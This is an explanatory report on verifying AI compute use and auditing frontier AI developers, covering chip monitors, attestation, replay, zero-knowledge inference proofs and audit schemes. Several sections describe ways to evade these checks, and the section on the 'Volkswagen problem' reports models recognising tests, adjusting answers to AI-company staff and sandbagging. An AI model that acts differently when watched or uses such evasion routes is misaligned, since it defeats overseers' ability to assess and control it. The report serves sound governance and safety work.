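If a verifier put one of these monitors on each of 100,000 chips, and each raised false alarms independently at the rate Kimpson measured, the verifier would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or more than 270,000 a day. That rate is based on a single alarm, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 300 to 63,000 an hour. The figure for busy chips is even less certain. The one alarm came during 8.35 hours of idle time. The monitor watched the chip generate answers for less than half an hour and raised no alarms, which is statistically compatible with as many as 6.3 an hour per chip, or 630,000 an hour across the data centre.

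If inspectors could investigate ten alarms a day, each chip could raise only one false alarm every 27 years. No plausible threshold will make false alarms that rare, but the verifier could look for groups of alarms. A large training run would occupy thousands of chips and trigger many monitors at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and investigate when, say, five chips in the same 72-chip rack raised one together. Such coincidences would be very rare if false alarms were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, because a software update or a surge of customers would affect every chip in the building at once. Every new model the operator wanted to serve would also need a new reference recording.

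### A trial in a working data centre

The evidence so far comes from a few chips and a simulated building. A government could get much better evidence by renting a data centre with 10,000 chips for three months, using it to serve real customers, and installing bandwidth limits, memory wipes and sensors. A hired team of attackers would control all the operator's software, know exactly how the detectors worked and be present when the verifiers made their reference recordings. The team would attempt 30 hidden training runs, each lasting about a day, on dates unknown to the verifiers.

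The organisers would compare the attackers' progress with that of a second team that trained the same model on the same number of unrestricted chips. A hundredfold slowdown would support Scher and Thiergart's target, while a slowdown of tenfold or less would mean that bandwidth limits delay a large violation only by months. If the verifiers detected all 30 runs, they could be 95% confident of catching at least 90% of similar ones. The trial would also provide nearly 900,000 chip-days of monitoring, enough to measure the false-alarm rate properly. At the target rate of one false alarm per chip every 27 years, the verifiers should see about 90 false alarms. The organisers would need to record how much the wipes and limits reduced the data centre's service to customers.

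The attackers should try to beat each safeguard separately and then all of them together, because the safeguards may interfere with one another. For example, the building's power meter works best when all the racks train in step, but a bandwidth limit gives someone who is cheating a good reason to let each rack train at its own pace.

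## Can a computation be re-run, attested or proved to an outsider?

A current sensor can show that a chip is doing something undeclared, but not which model produced a particular answer. To identify the model, the verifier has to check the computation itself. The chip can sign a statement about the software it runs (attestation), inspectors can record the computation and re-run part of it (replay), or the prover can supply a mathematical proof that a given model produced the answer.

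These methods differ mainly in what the verifier has to trust. With attestation, the verifier must trust the chip and its maker. With replay, the verifier must trust recording devices and a second set of computers. A proof requires trust only in mathematics and in software the verifier can run independently, but it covers only the answers somebody asks about.

### What a chip can sign

Attestation starts when the server does:

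1. A small program built into the hardware checks that an approved developer signed the next piece of software, calculates a commitment to it and runs it. That piece checks the next one, and so on up to the program that runs the model. Engineers call this secure boot.
2. The chip sets up a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or change unnoticed, and loads the model there.
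3. As in a location check, the verifier sends a random number for the chip to sign, but this time the chip signs the commitments along with it.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the commitments against a list of approved software and models.

The approved software can then sign a log entry for every job, with commitments to the model, the prompt and the answer. If the company loaded a different model, the next attestation would show it.

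noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a design of this type that Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs sketched in June 2025. A security chip measures every stage of start-up, and a separate server releases decryption keys only if the measurements match. Anthropic suggests that the program that loads the model might one day also require a signature from a safety classifier before it runs a request. A regulator could use the same check to block unapproved models. Most companies today can show an auditor only ordinary logs, and noze points out that Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't log requests unless the customer turns logging on.

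Current trusted execution environments are also typically impractical for the most powerful models because the models' weights take up several terabytes, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would go further than signing logs. A second, secured processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-evident enclosure, and everything going in or out of the chip would pass through it. The owner would declare each job as a graph of operations. The secured processor would check that the chip is doing that job and enforce whatever rule the parties have agreed. For a cap on training, the processors in a cluster would add up the operations performed on one model and stop the run at 10^26. The parties could change the rule later with a signed software update, so it matters who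 can sign one. No inspector would need to see the code. But engineers still have to develop the enclosure, the secured processor, a reliable way to compare the declared graph with the real work, and software to check the rules automatically.

### Why a rival might not believe the chip

An American company that rents chips from an American cloud provider can reasonably rely on attestation. The provider has little to gain from attacking its own hardware, and both can sue the manufacturer. China would have less reason to trust signed statements from chips inside American data centres, because the party it suspects would have physical control of the chips and influence over their manufacturer.

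Someone with physical access to a chip can open it, probe its wiring or disturb its power supply to extract its key. They can then use the key to sign anything, including a false log of customer service for a month the chip spent training. noze reports that Nvidia's own white paper on the H100's protected mode lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as out of scope. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for agreements between rival states, notes that a state could secretly test attacks on copies of the equipment and use only the ones that worked reliably. This weakens the usual reassurance that fear of being exposed by a failed attempt will deter cheating.

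The manufacturer could also tamper with the chip. Researchers have built hidden functions into chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which adds no circuits and is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and by the draft's account they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. AI processors are far more complex, so the draft recommends that the field put very little effort into general-purpose chips that two rival states would both trust. FlexHEG has a smaller version of this problem, since its secured processor is simpler than an AI chip but both sides still have to trust it.

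### Recording the traffic and running it again

Replay avoids trusting the AI chips at all. A network tap records what passes between the chips and the outside world, and the verifier later checks a random part of the record. The draft design works roughly like this:

1. The tap copies the traffic, calculates commitments to it and sends only those to the verifier. The prover keeps the traffic itself.
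2. The prover writes a manifest that says which stretch of traffic belongs to which job, for instance one customer's prompt and the answer.
3. The verifier picks commitments at random. The prover must hand over the matching traffic, together with the model and settings that it says it used, to a sealed group of computers inside the data centre.
4. Those computers check the traffic against the commitments, run the model on the prompt again and compare the result with the recorded answer.
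5. Only a short verdict leaves the sealed area.

If the prover can't produce traffic that matches a commitment, it has failed the check. A re-run that gives a different answer is more ambiguous. The cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and a cheating prover could blame every discrepancy on a malfunction.

The device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues taps only the links to the outside world. They acknowledge that it doesn't directly prevent a hidden computation, though it makes the result hard to get out of the building. Adding taps on the internal network could record the data that chips exchange while they work, but that network carries far more traffic than the outside links.

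### The odds of escaping a random check

Suppose the prover carries out *k* illicit computations, and the verifier checks each recorded computation with probability *f*. If the checks are independent and never miss a false record, the chance that the prover escapes is

(1 − *f*)^*k*

If a verifier checks one computation in a thousand (*f* = 0.1%), a prover's chance of escaping detection falls with each illicit computation, to about 37% after 1,000 and 0.7% after 5,000.

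A large training run would involve far more than 5,000 records. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word) performs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a 10,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^15. If the rules cap each record at that much work, a run of 10^26 operations needs at least 50 billion records. A verifier who checked one record in a billion would still expect to check about 50, and the prover's chance of escaping detection in all 50 checks would be negligible.

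Two problems are harder than setting the sampling rate. Sampling can't find a computation that left no record, so *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* also proposes a capacity check. Much like the earlier comparison of a log with a power meter, the verifier compares the computation or memory that the declared requests need with what the chips can provide. The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it, which is hard to guarantee because even an honestly reported computation can give a different result when re-run.

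### Rounding errors leave room to hide

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. But if the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An AI chip splits its sums among thousands of small processors, and the order of addition can depend on how many requests the chip is handling together. The difference is usually harmless, but when two possible next words are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then be entirely different.

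One remedy is software that always adds in the same order. The Chinese developer DeepSeek and the American company Thinking Machines reportedly use such software in production, and Thinking Machines estimates the slowdown at about 5%. Another remedy is to record what determined the order. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the prover would need to declare the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the running log needs one extra whole number per step. The draft's author has used this method to reproduce a small model's results exactly, with software that imitates the original chip. The imitation is slow, and nobody has shown that it works for a frontier service.

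A verifier could also accept small differences. Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, compares the tokens in an answer with those that a trusted copy of the model predicts, which helps distinguish numerical noise from a swapped model or an error. This is probably enough for a customer checking whether a provider is cheating, but a state has to worry about what an adversary could put within the permitted differences.

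*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that current prototypes tolerate a mismatch of about 1%. For a rack allowed to send out 100 kB a second, that leaves about 86 MB a day that replay can't account for. According to the paper, this limit probably wouldn't stop training by trial and error, in which a small hidden cluster needs only the best of what the monitored chips produce. It recommends keeping the unexplained share below 0.01%, or under 1 MB a day. A later note by the same author gives a more optimistic assessment, describing replay and the memory check as probably workable and predicting prototypes of some of these measures within months.

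Besides prompts and answers, a data centre's links carry remote logins, software updates and stored files. No model produced that traffic, so re-running a model can't reproduce it. In the draft design, every outgoing byte would ideally follow from the incoming data, but the draft lists how close a working data centre could get to this as an open question.

### Whose computers run the replay?

A verifier that brings its own computers can be sure they run the declared program, but those computers will handle the prover's weights and customer messages. Using computers supplied by the prover keeps those secrets safe but makes the results much less trustworthy.

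The draft design uses at least three separate groups of computers in the sealed area: one that the prover trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each receives the same data, and a verdict leaves the area only if all agree. A corrupt machine can therefore block a verdict but can't forge one without the others' help. Small, simple computers make the comparisons and pass the heavy calculation to fast chips that nobody has to trust. They give a fast chip the prompt but never the recorded answer, so the chip can't simply copy that answer.

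Some risk of a leak remains, especially for ideas, which are much harder to protect than model weights. If the shielding limited a malicious computer to leaking 1,000 bits a second, a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take about 250 years to leak, but 100 kB of code describing a valuable new training method would take 13 minutes.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter et al., 2026) tries to avoid the problem by verifying less about the computation. The verifier wouldn't learn which program the data centre runs, only whether the work falls into small, separate pieces. The prover commits to a fixed set of files, such as a model and the code that runs it, and must then show that each output follows from those files, a small input and a limited amount of computation. Because the verifier checks only commitments and quantities,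 the work can be replayed on hardware the prover controls.

Customer service passes this test easily, since even a million-token prompt is only about 2 MB. Training should fail it, because each step depends on the changes made by all the earlier steps. For a trillion-parameter model, the weights and the training algorithm's running averages take up about 10 TB, five million times as much as that prompt. Anyone disguising a training step as a separate piece of work would have to supply all of that as input.

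Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass while running frontier training, even with algorithms designed for the purpose. The size of the gap makes this plausible for any method now in use. It is less certain for algorithms nobody has invented yet, since compression has already cut training traffic more than a hundredfold. The set of files also has to stay fixed. A company that could commit to new weights every hour could train a little elsewhere between commitments, so the rules would have to limit how often it can change models. The monitored chips could also still use an approved model to generate training text for a hidden cluster.

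### Proving an answer without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof would let the prover keep its weights secret without having to replace its computers. The prover first publishes a commitment to the weights. It later proves that the committed weights produce a given answer to a given prompt, without revealing anything else about them.

A verifier can check some calculations with far less computation than repeating them would take. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the prover claims that table A times table B equals table C, and each table has 10,000 rows and columns. Multiplying A by B takes a trillion multiplications of individual numbers. The verifier can instead choose a column of random numbers, *r*, and check that A × (B × *r*) equals C × *r*, which takes only 300 million. If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ.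 Modern proof systems extend this method to whole models and apply it to values the prover has committed to, so the verifier never sees the tables.

The claim to be proved needs careful wording. In *Sable* (2026), it includes the commitment to the weights, the settings for choosing words, the prompt, the answer and a random number from the customer. Models usually pick among likely words at random. The customer's number goes into the seed for those choices, so the server can't simply choose a convenient seed. The proof must also show that the answer ended where the model would have ended it. Otherwise a server could cut off a correct answer before a warning at the end, and the shortened answer would still count as correct.

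Cost has been the main objection to such proofs, and it has fallen quickly:

| System | Model | Hardware | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML (2024) | 81 million parameters | 128 processor cores and 1 TB of memory | About an hour for 189 million operations |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One Nvidia A100 | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens, or 2.6 tokens a second |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token | One Nvidia H100 and 24 processor cores | 110 tokens a second |

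An H100 could perform ZKML's 189 million operations in less than a microsecond. The later improvement comes partly from faster chips but mostly from better methods.

Anthropic built FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and released it in early November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the prover takes about 39 minutes to commit to a model, and that this commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is just under 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 21 seconds. The proof took on average about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model normally, and 94 times as much under the heaviest load.

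No company will prove every answer when proofs take that much compute, but the sampling formula applies here as well. If a proof takes 80 times as much compute as the answer, a data centre that set aside 0.1% of its compute could prove one output in 80,000. Someone who used an unapproved model for 1,000 answers would escape detection nearly 99% of the time, but a training run disguised as 50 billion answers would have more than 600,000 of them checked. Even if a proof took a million times as much compute as the answer, about 50 would be checked. The old objection that proofs take too much compute is therefore a good reason not to promise customers a proof of every answer, but it does little to rule out using proofs to catch large training runs.

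### Gaps between the proof and the data centre

A sound proof shows what a model would answer, but not which chips produced the answer or what else they did. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes proofs for models of up to 70 billion parameters, warns that proving a replay is not evidence that the original run took place. A treaty verifier would still need taps to make sure the prover had committed to all its outputs, and a capacity check to look for work that produced no outputs.

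Rounding is also a problem for proofs, because proof systems calculate with whole numbers while AI chips use rounded decimals. The proof system has to either imitate the chip's rounding exactly or allow a range of values. *Seal, Then Sample* allows a range but doesn't prove that every calculation within it gives the same words. Some methods, such as the one in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), need less computation because they check only samples of the calculation, but they give a weaker guarantee.

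Software errors are a more ordinary danger. Mistakes in earlier proof systems have let provers "prove" false statements without anyone noticing. To guard against this, FlashProve's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that the protocol is sound. The team also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test. But as Pogorelec reports, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system, and people still have to compare them by hand. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes the company describing the release as "intermediate progress". No laboratory plans to deploy it yet, according to a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*.

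Even so, proof of model identity looks like the most practical early use of these methods. It could show that the model on sale is the one an auditor tested, without the trusted hardware that commitments alone would need. Companies also have reasons to want this. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions protection against insiders who tamper with a deployed model, and a buyer could confirm that a provider hadn't substituted a cheaper one. This requires no treaty, and a company could start with occasional proofs for auditors.

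### Can anyone tell training from inference?

Knowing that a computation took place as declared doesn't settle whether a rule allowed it. For inference-only verification, someone has to decide what counts as training, which may not be obvious from a program's code. Computer scientists have proved that no general procedure can work out what every possible program does. The simplest solution is for the parties to approve a list of models and code for running them, and to treat any record that doesn't match the list as a violation, whatever the program was for. The list would have to keep up with companies that update their software every few days, and it would stop companies from adapting models to customers' data, which is a legitimate business.

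Judging a computation from outside signs is becoming less reliable, partly because training can now run with little network traffic. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that large-scale inference is also becoming harder to recognize, because newer models activate only some of their parameters for each request and some networks split a single request among machines in different places. This is a good reason to check records instead of relying on outside signs, but it also means that some of the relevant machines may be outside any building with a network tap.

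There is a strong practical case for starting with inference, because a few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves and a tap around each such group would capture mainly prompts, answers and file transfers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* says that a verifier monitoring training would need a perimeter around the entire cluster or taps that could handle its extremely fast internal traffic. Lucid Computing, which sells verification technology, proposes an even more gradual start in *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. It would begin by throttling traffic between small groups of chips and add taps and replay later.

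Inference-only verification is close to what governments need if they halt frontier training altogether. But if they allow training up to a cap, as Plan A in effect does by letting abilities rise slowly, somebody has to verify the permitted runs too. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that proofs could eventually do this by showing how much compute a run used, what kind of training it was and whether the data passed agreed filters. They think such a system would have to add less than 10% to the cost of training to be worth using. FlashProve's overhead is about 7,000 to 9,000%. That figure is for inference and without sampling, so it isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that reaching the 10% target would depend heavily on proving only selected parts of a run.

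An approved model can also do forbidden work. If the worry is AI systems that automate AI research, the dangerous activity may be inference by thousands of copies of an approved model. The draft design treats forbidden use of an approved model as the hardest violation to catch. It would have an AI inspector read the sampled records inside the sealed area and release only a brief verdict. One existing prototype can return only true, false, unsure or error. An operator would have a strong incentive to write records that mislead the inspector, and researchers don't yet know how well such inspectors resist that.

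### Demonstrations that would narrow the dispute

The most useful experiment would measure how much monitored chips can still contribute to training. One team would get 5% of a cluster unrestricted, plus the other 95% under taps, replay and a capacity check. A second team would get only the unrestricted 5%. Both would try to improve the same model for three months. If the first team did no better than the second, the monitored chips would have been useless for training, and inference-only verification should come first. If the first team did nearly as well as a team with unrestricted use of the whole cluster, governments that want to stop training would have to shut chips down until a better verification method existed.

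Replay needs a test on a real service. An operator could serve a frontier model to paying customers from a few hundred chips while the verifier re-ran 30,000 randomly chosen answers. If every re-run matched the original answer exactly, the verifier could be 95% confident that the mismatch rate was below 0.01%. The operator should change its software several times during the trial, since exact replay of a system that never changes would prove little about whether replay works in commercial practice.

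To test attestation, a hired team should be given current chips, ordinary laboratory equipment and six months to forge a signed log. If the team succeeded cheaply, attestation would be suitable only for domestic rules and commercial contracts. Failure would be less informative, because a state could spend far more on forging a log.

Zero-knowledge proofs have to move from a prototype to a model that a company sells. The company would commit to every answer the model gave for a month, and an outside party would choose which ones to prove. The proofs would have to match the words that customers received, including any effects of rounding in the model's calculations. Meanwhile, independent experts could offer a reward for any false statement that the verifier accepts.

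## Can independent auditors and evaluators learn what they need to know?

Even proof that a company is selling the same model an auditor tested wouldn't show whether the tests were any good, whether the company has a more dangerous model it never offered for testing, or whether managers read the results before approving the release. To find out, someone has to go through the company's records and talk to its staff.

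*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. Most have only black-box access to the models, and those who get more usually work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case with the developer. Proposals to strengthen independent evaluation differ on who appoints the auditor, how much the auditor may see and what happens after a bad report.

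### Registers and licensed certifiers

The least demanding scheme has no auditor. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) proposes a national register of frontier models. Before deploying such a model in the country, a developer would have to tell the government how much compute and data it used to train the model, where the data came from, how many parameters the model has, what tests it ran, and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. Registration wouldn't require the model to pass any test. Officials would keep the disclosures confidential, as they do with tax returns, and could penalise fraud and omissions.

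Buyers would do much of the enforcement. A business that bought access to a model would have to check that the model was registered, much as an employer has to check that a new recruit is allowed to work in the country. Software might repeat the check every time the buyer's program called the model. If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that its competitors hadn't tested for, the government could suspend registrations and quickly halt commercial use. But developers would still write their own entries. The duty to register would fall on developers who want to deploy a model, so a model used only for a company's own research might never appear in the register.

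*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise private bodies to certify AI developers, which could choose whether to take part. A participating developer would have to show its certifier that it met a heightened standard of care. In return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could no longer sue the developer under tort law, the civil law on compensation for harm. Certifiers would assess the whole firm rather than each model, because developers now change their models almost every week.

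Ball wants several certifiers to compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Competition might produce better methods, or it might reward the least demanding certifier, and Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The scheme's drawback is the legal protection it gives companies. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in exchange for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. Lawsuits also force companies to hand over internal documents, so a shield would remove one of the few ways outsiders can already see them.

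### Four levels of audit

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of frontier AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by how much confidence they justify. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Cost | What the auditor can still miss |
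|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | Samples of logs and training data, compute records, safety cases, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
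| 3 | Several years | All models and their weights, all training data, any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Collusion, compromised monitoring equipment or hardware |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, chip attestation and unannounced inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

At the first two levels, auditors can find mistakes and sloppy work, but they assume that the company isn't deceiving them, so much of their evidence is not externally anchored. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first level 1 audits. They estimate, with uncertainty, that level 3 might become feasible in early 2027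 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. A treaty between the United States and China would probably need level 4. That level relies on the same attestation and cryptographic records that engineers are still trying to make trustworthy, so better auditing would not remove the need for verification hardware.

An auditor who assesses a model correctly can still be wrong about the company. The company may have a well-behaved public product but also an internal tool with far broader permissions. It may relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool the week after the audit. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its computing hardware and how managers make decisions. They also want each certificate to list its assumptions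 and to lapse when any of them stops being true.

### OpenAI's blueprint and its missing parts

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2, 2026) proposed a federal law with three kinds of outside scrutiny. Each large developer would hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complied with the law and with its own safety framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, would evaluate the most capable models before public release. Organisations certified by CAISI would also make periodic technical assessments covering powerful models in internal use and progress towards AI that speeds up its own development.

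CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed the legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) examines what each provision of the blueprint would need to work. Khan concludes that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advisory, and that it would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest, because they would get automatic permission if CAISI missed its deadline. A short extension would be safer. The annual audit would test whether a company followed its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions fair. Khan suggests that companies file an unredacted copy of the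 report with a regulator.

Much of what the law would rely on doesn't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure progress towards self-improving AI and no settled definition of "severe risk", and there are too few qualified auditors. Definitions can take years. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting critical cyber incidents, officials had still not decided which incidents companies must report. The blueprint would also override state laws on the same risks, including California's SB 53, which is already in force. Khan's main worry is that Congress could do this before CAISI has working methods, so the state rules would disappear before the federal ones could function.

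Khan also questions the need for private auditors. Governments usually license private assessors when there is too much work for officials, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors might start sooner, and they wouldn't depend on the companies for their income. Brundage and colleagues object to such proposals, arguing that governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and that private auditors prevent one institution from holding too much power over AI. They still want the government to set standards and punish negligent auditors. Khan's argument about the small number of developers seems stronger for the next few years, although new model versions and internal deployments could multiply the work.

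### Paying the auditor and letting the auditor in

Having so few developers makes it harder for private auditors to stay independent. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15% of its fees. An auditor that charged five frontier developers equally would get 20% of its fees from each, and losing one contract could force it to dismiss a fifth of its staff. Financial auditors that depended on a few large clients failed to prevent the scandals at Enron and Wirecard. The Boeing 737 MAX disasters showed the danger of leaving too much certification to the manufacturer.

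Insurers could pay for audits instead, or the money could come from a fund run by a regulator or from a levy on the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues think insurers have good reason to want accurate assessments, but they find little evidence on how well such arrangements work and don't recommend one. They do recommend an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors, with the power to inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. Auditors may also need some legal protection, because they are far smaller than the companies they examine and might face a lawsuit they couldn't afford if they published an honest but damaging report.

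Arranging access for auditors is as hard as arranging their payment. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes Amodei's September 2026 proposal to place outside evaluators inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not redact findings just because they were unfavourable.

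Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. But auditors who share an office with the staff may become their friends. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Regulators of the largest banks already accept this risk by embedding their own examiners. Rotating the evaluators and having someone else decide disputes over redactions would reduce the risk.

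Deep access seems worth having. In October 2026, METR reported that an outside review had found gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. Chinese developers appear further from allowing such reviews, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no independent testing of Chinese frontier systems before release.

### When the product recognises the test

An auditor with full access and no conflict of interest could still be misled by the product. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this as the "Volkswagen problem".

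From 2008 to 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that fully engaged the emission controls only during official tests. Software can easily recognise a laboratory test because the car stands on rollers, its speed follows a published schedule and nobody turns the steering wheel. The cars passed for years before the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had researchers at West Virginia University drive some of them on ordinary roads with a portable instrument that measured the exhaust. The council had expected the cars to be fairly clean, but they emitted up to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as American rules allowed. Further investigation uncovered the software, and in September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of breaking the law. The European Union added road measurements to its approval procedure the following year.

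The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars. They brought their own instrument, and the software couldn't detect from the drive that anyone was measuring. An AI evaluator can do something similar by opening an ordinary customer account and submitting tasks that resemble real work. But outsiders can't get an account for a model that the company uses only internally. To see how that model behaves outside a test, the evaluator needs records of the work it does for employees.

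AI models may distinguish tests from real use even if no engineer intended it, so there may be no responsible employee for an auditor to interview. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that considers this possibility won't necessarily act on it. But suppose a model suspected a test in 96% of tests, always behaved well when it did, and otherwise did something dangerous 1% of the time. In 1,000 tests, it would be unsuspecting in only about 40, and the chance that any of those revealed the danger would be about 33%. If the model never suspected a test, 1,000 tests would almost certainly reveal the danger.

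Some evidence suggests that models adjust to their audience. Krywko reports an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, which gave frontier models the same tasks but varied the identity of the person asking. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work for an AI company. Older models' intermediate reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but newer models' reasoning does not, which makes the effect harder to spot.

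Chiodo's remedy is to sample the model's behaviour when it shows no sign of having detected observation. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use can't reveal new problems before they happen. Road measurements had the same limitation, since they exposed Volkswagen only after it had sold the cars. Evaluators therefore also need deliberate tests, and some precautions make these harder to game. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep or train on an auditor's private test questions. Auditors can hide distinctive markers in the questions to find out later whether a company broke the promise. They can also look inside the model for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Evaluators still have no equivalent of the exhaust meter, because there is no agreed unit for how deceptive a model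 is.

### Auditing the use of compute

Computing time does have a unit of measurement, and in November 2026 AI Futures Project proposed that auditors start by checking how companies divide it between research and customers. The group thinks rules based on risk assessments would be ideal if governments applied them well, but that such rules are vulnerable to malice and incompetence because the assessments are subjective.

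Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues with medium confidence that almost any slowdown short of switching off the chips would need such checks. A company could evade most rules by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. If a rule delayed the internal use of new models, for example, an auditor would have to confirm that none of the company's chips was running one. Lifland also thinks that a rule should slow research as well as large training runs. Otherwise better algorithms would accumulate, and thieves could steal them or the next permitted run could produce a sudden jump in ability.

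Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the disclosures would work:

1. The company logs every job on its chips. Each entry gives the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. A research entry also points to the code and data, and to any AI agent that started the job. An entry for inference identifies the model and the number of tokens, says whether the output feeds into training, and includes the transcript unless the customer has a contract under which the company keeps no data.
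2. The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and employees then sort the jobs into capabilities work, which helps to make AI more capable, and everything else. The company also estimates how much compute was idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and a description of any discrepancy that the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes about 30 randomly chosen research projects that it classified as non-capabilities work.
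4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one example, a company under no restriction devotes 66% of its compute to capabilities work, including 2% for customer conversations that it later uses for training. In a second example, with a slowdown in force, capabilities work falls to 20% and serving customers takes 51%.

The disclosure needs to carry legal risk for whoever signs it. Dean and Larsen would first attach it to the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then move it into financial reports or make it a direct legal duty. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the numbers to protect themselves. But executives could still lie, and employees could hide work from them.

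The auditor has to confirm that the visible chips did what the company says and that the company isn't using any others. Undeclared chips are hard to find even for a state, and the auditor also has to account for chips that belong to somebody else. A company could have a partner run its experiments, or use a competitor's model for its research, and its own log would still look correct. Dean and Larsen regard this as one of the most worrying loopholes. Another arises when a customer's contract forbids keeping transcripts. That customer might be doing research for the company, and the auditor can't read what the model did for it.

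A company could also split a large job into small ones that attract less attention. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist propose a way to detect this using information a cloud provider could realistically collect. AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute and ask whether each is capabilities research. That would be efficient against a careless company, but one that knew the method would keep its jobs small, so auditors would also need random checks.

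### A 6% error and a disputed definition

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method couldn't withstand the pressure of a real slowdown. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to deceive them. This figure is their estimate for a proposed system, and no auditor has measured it in practice.

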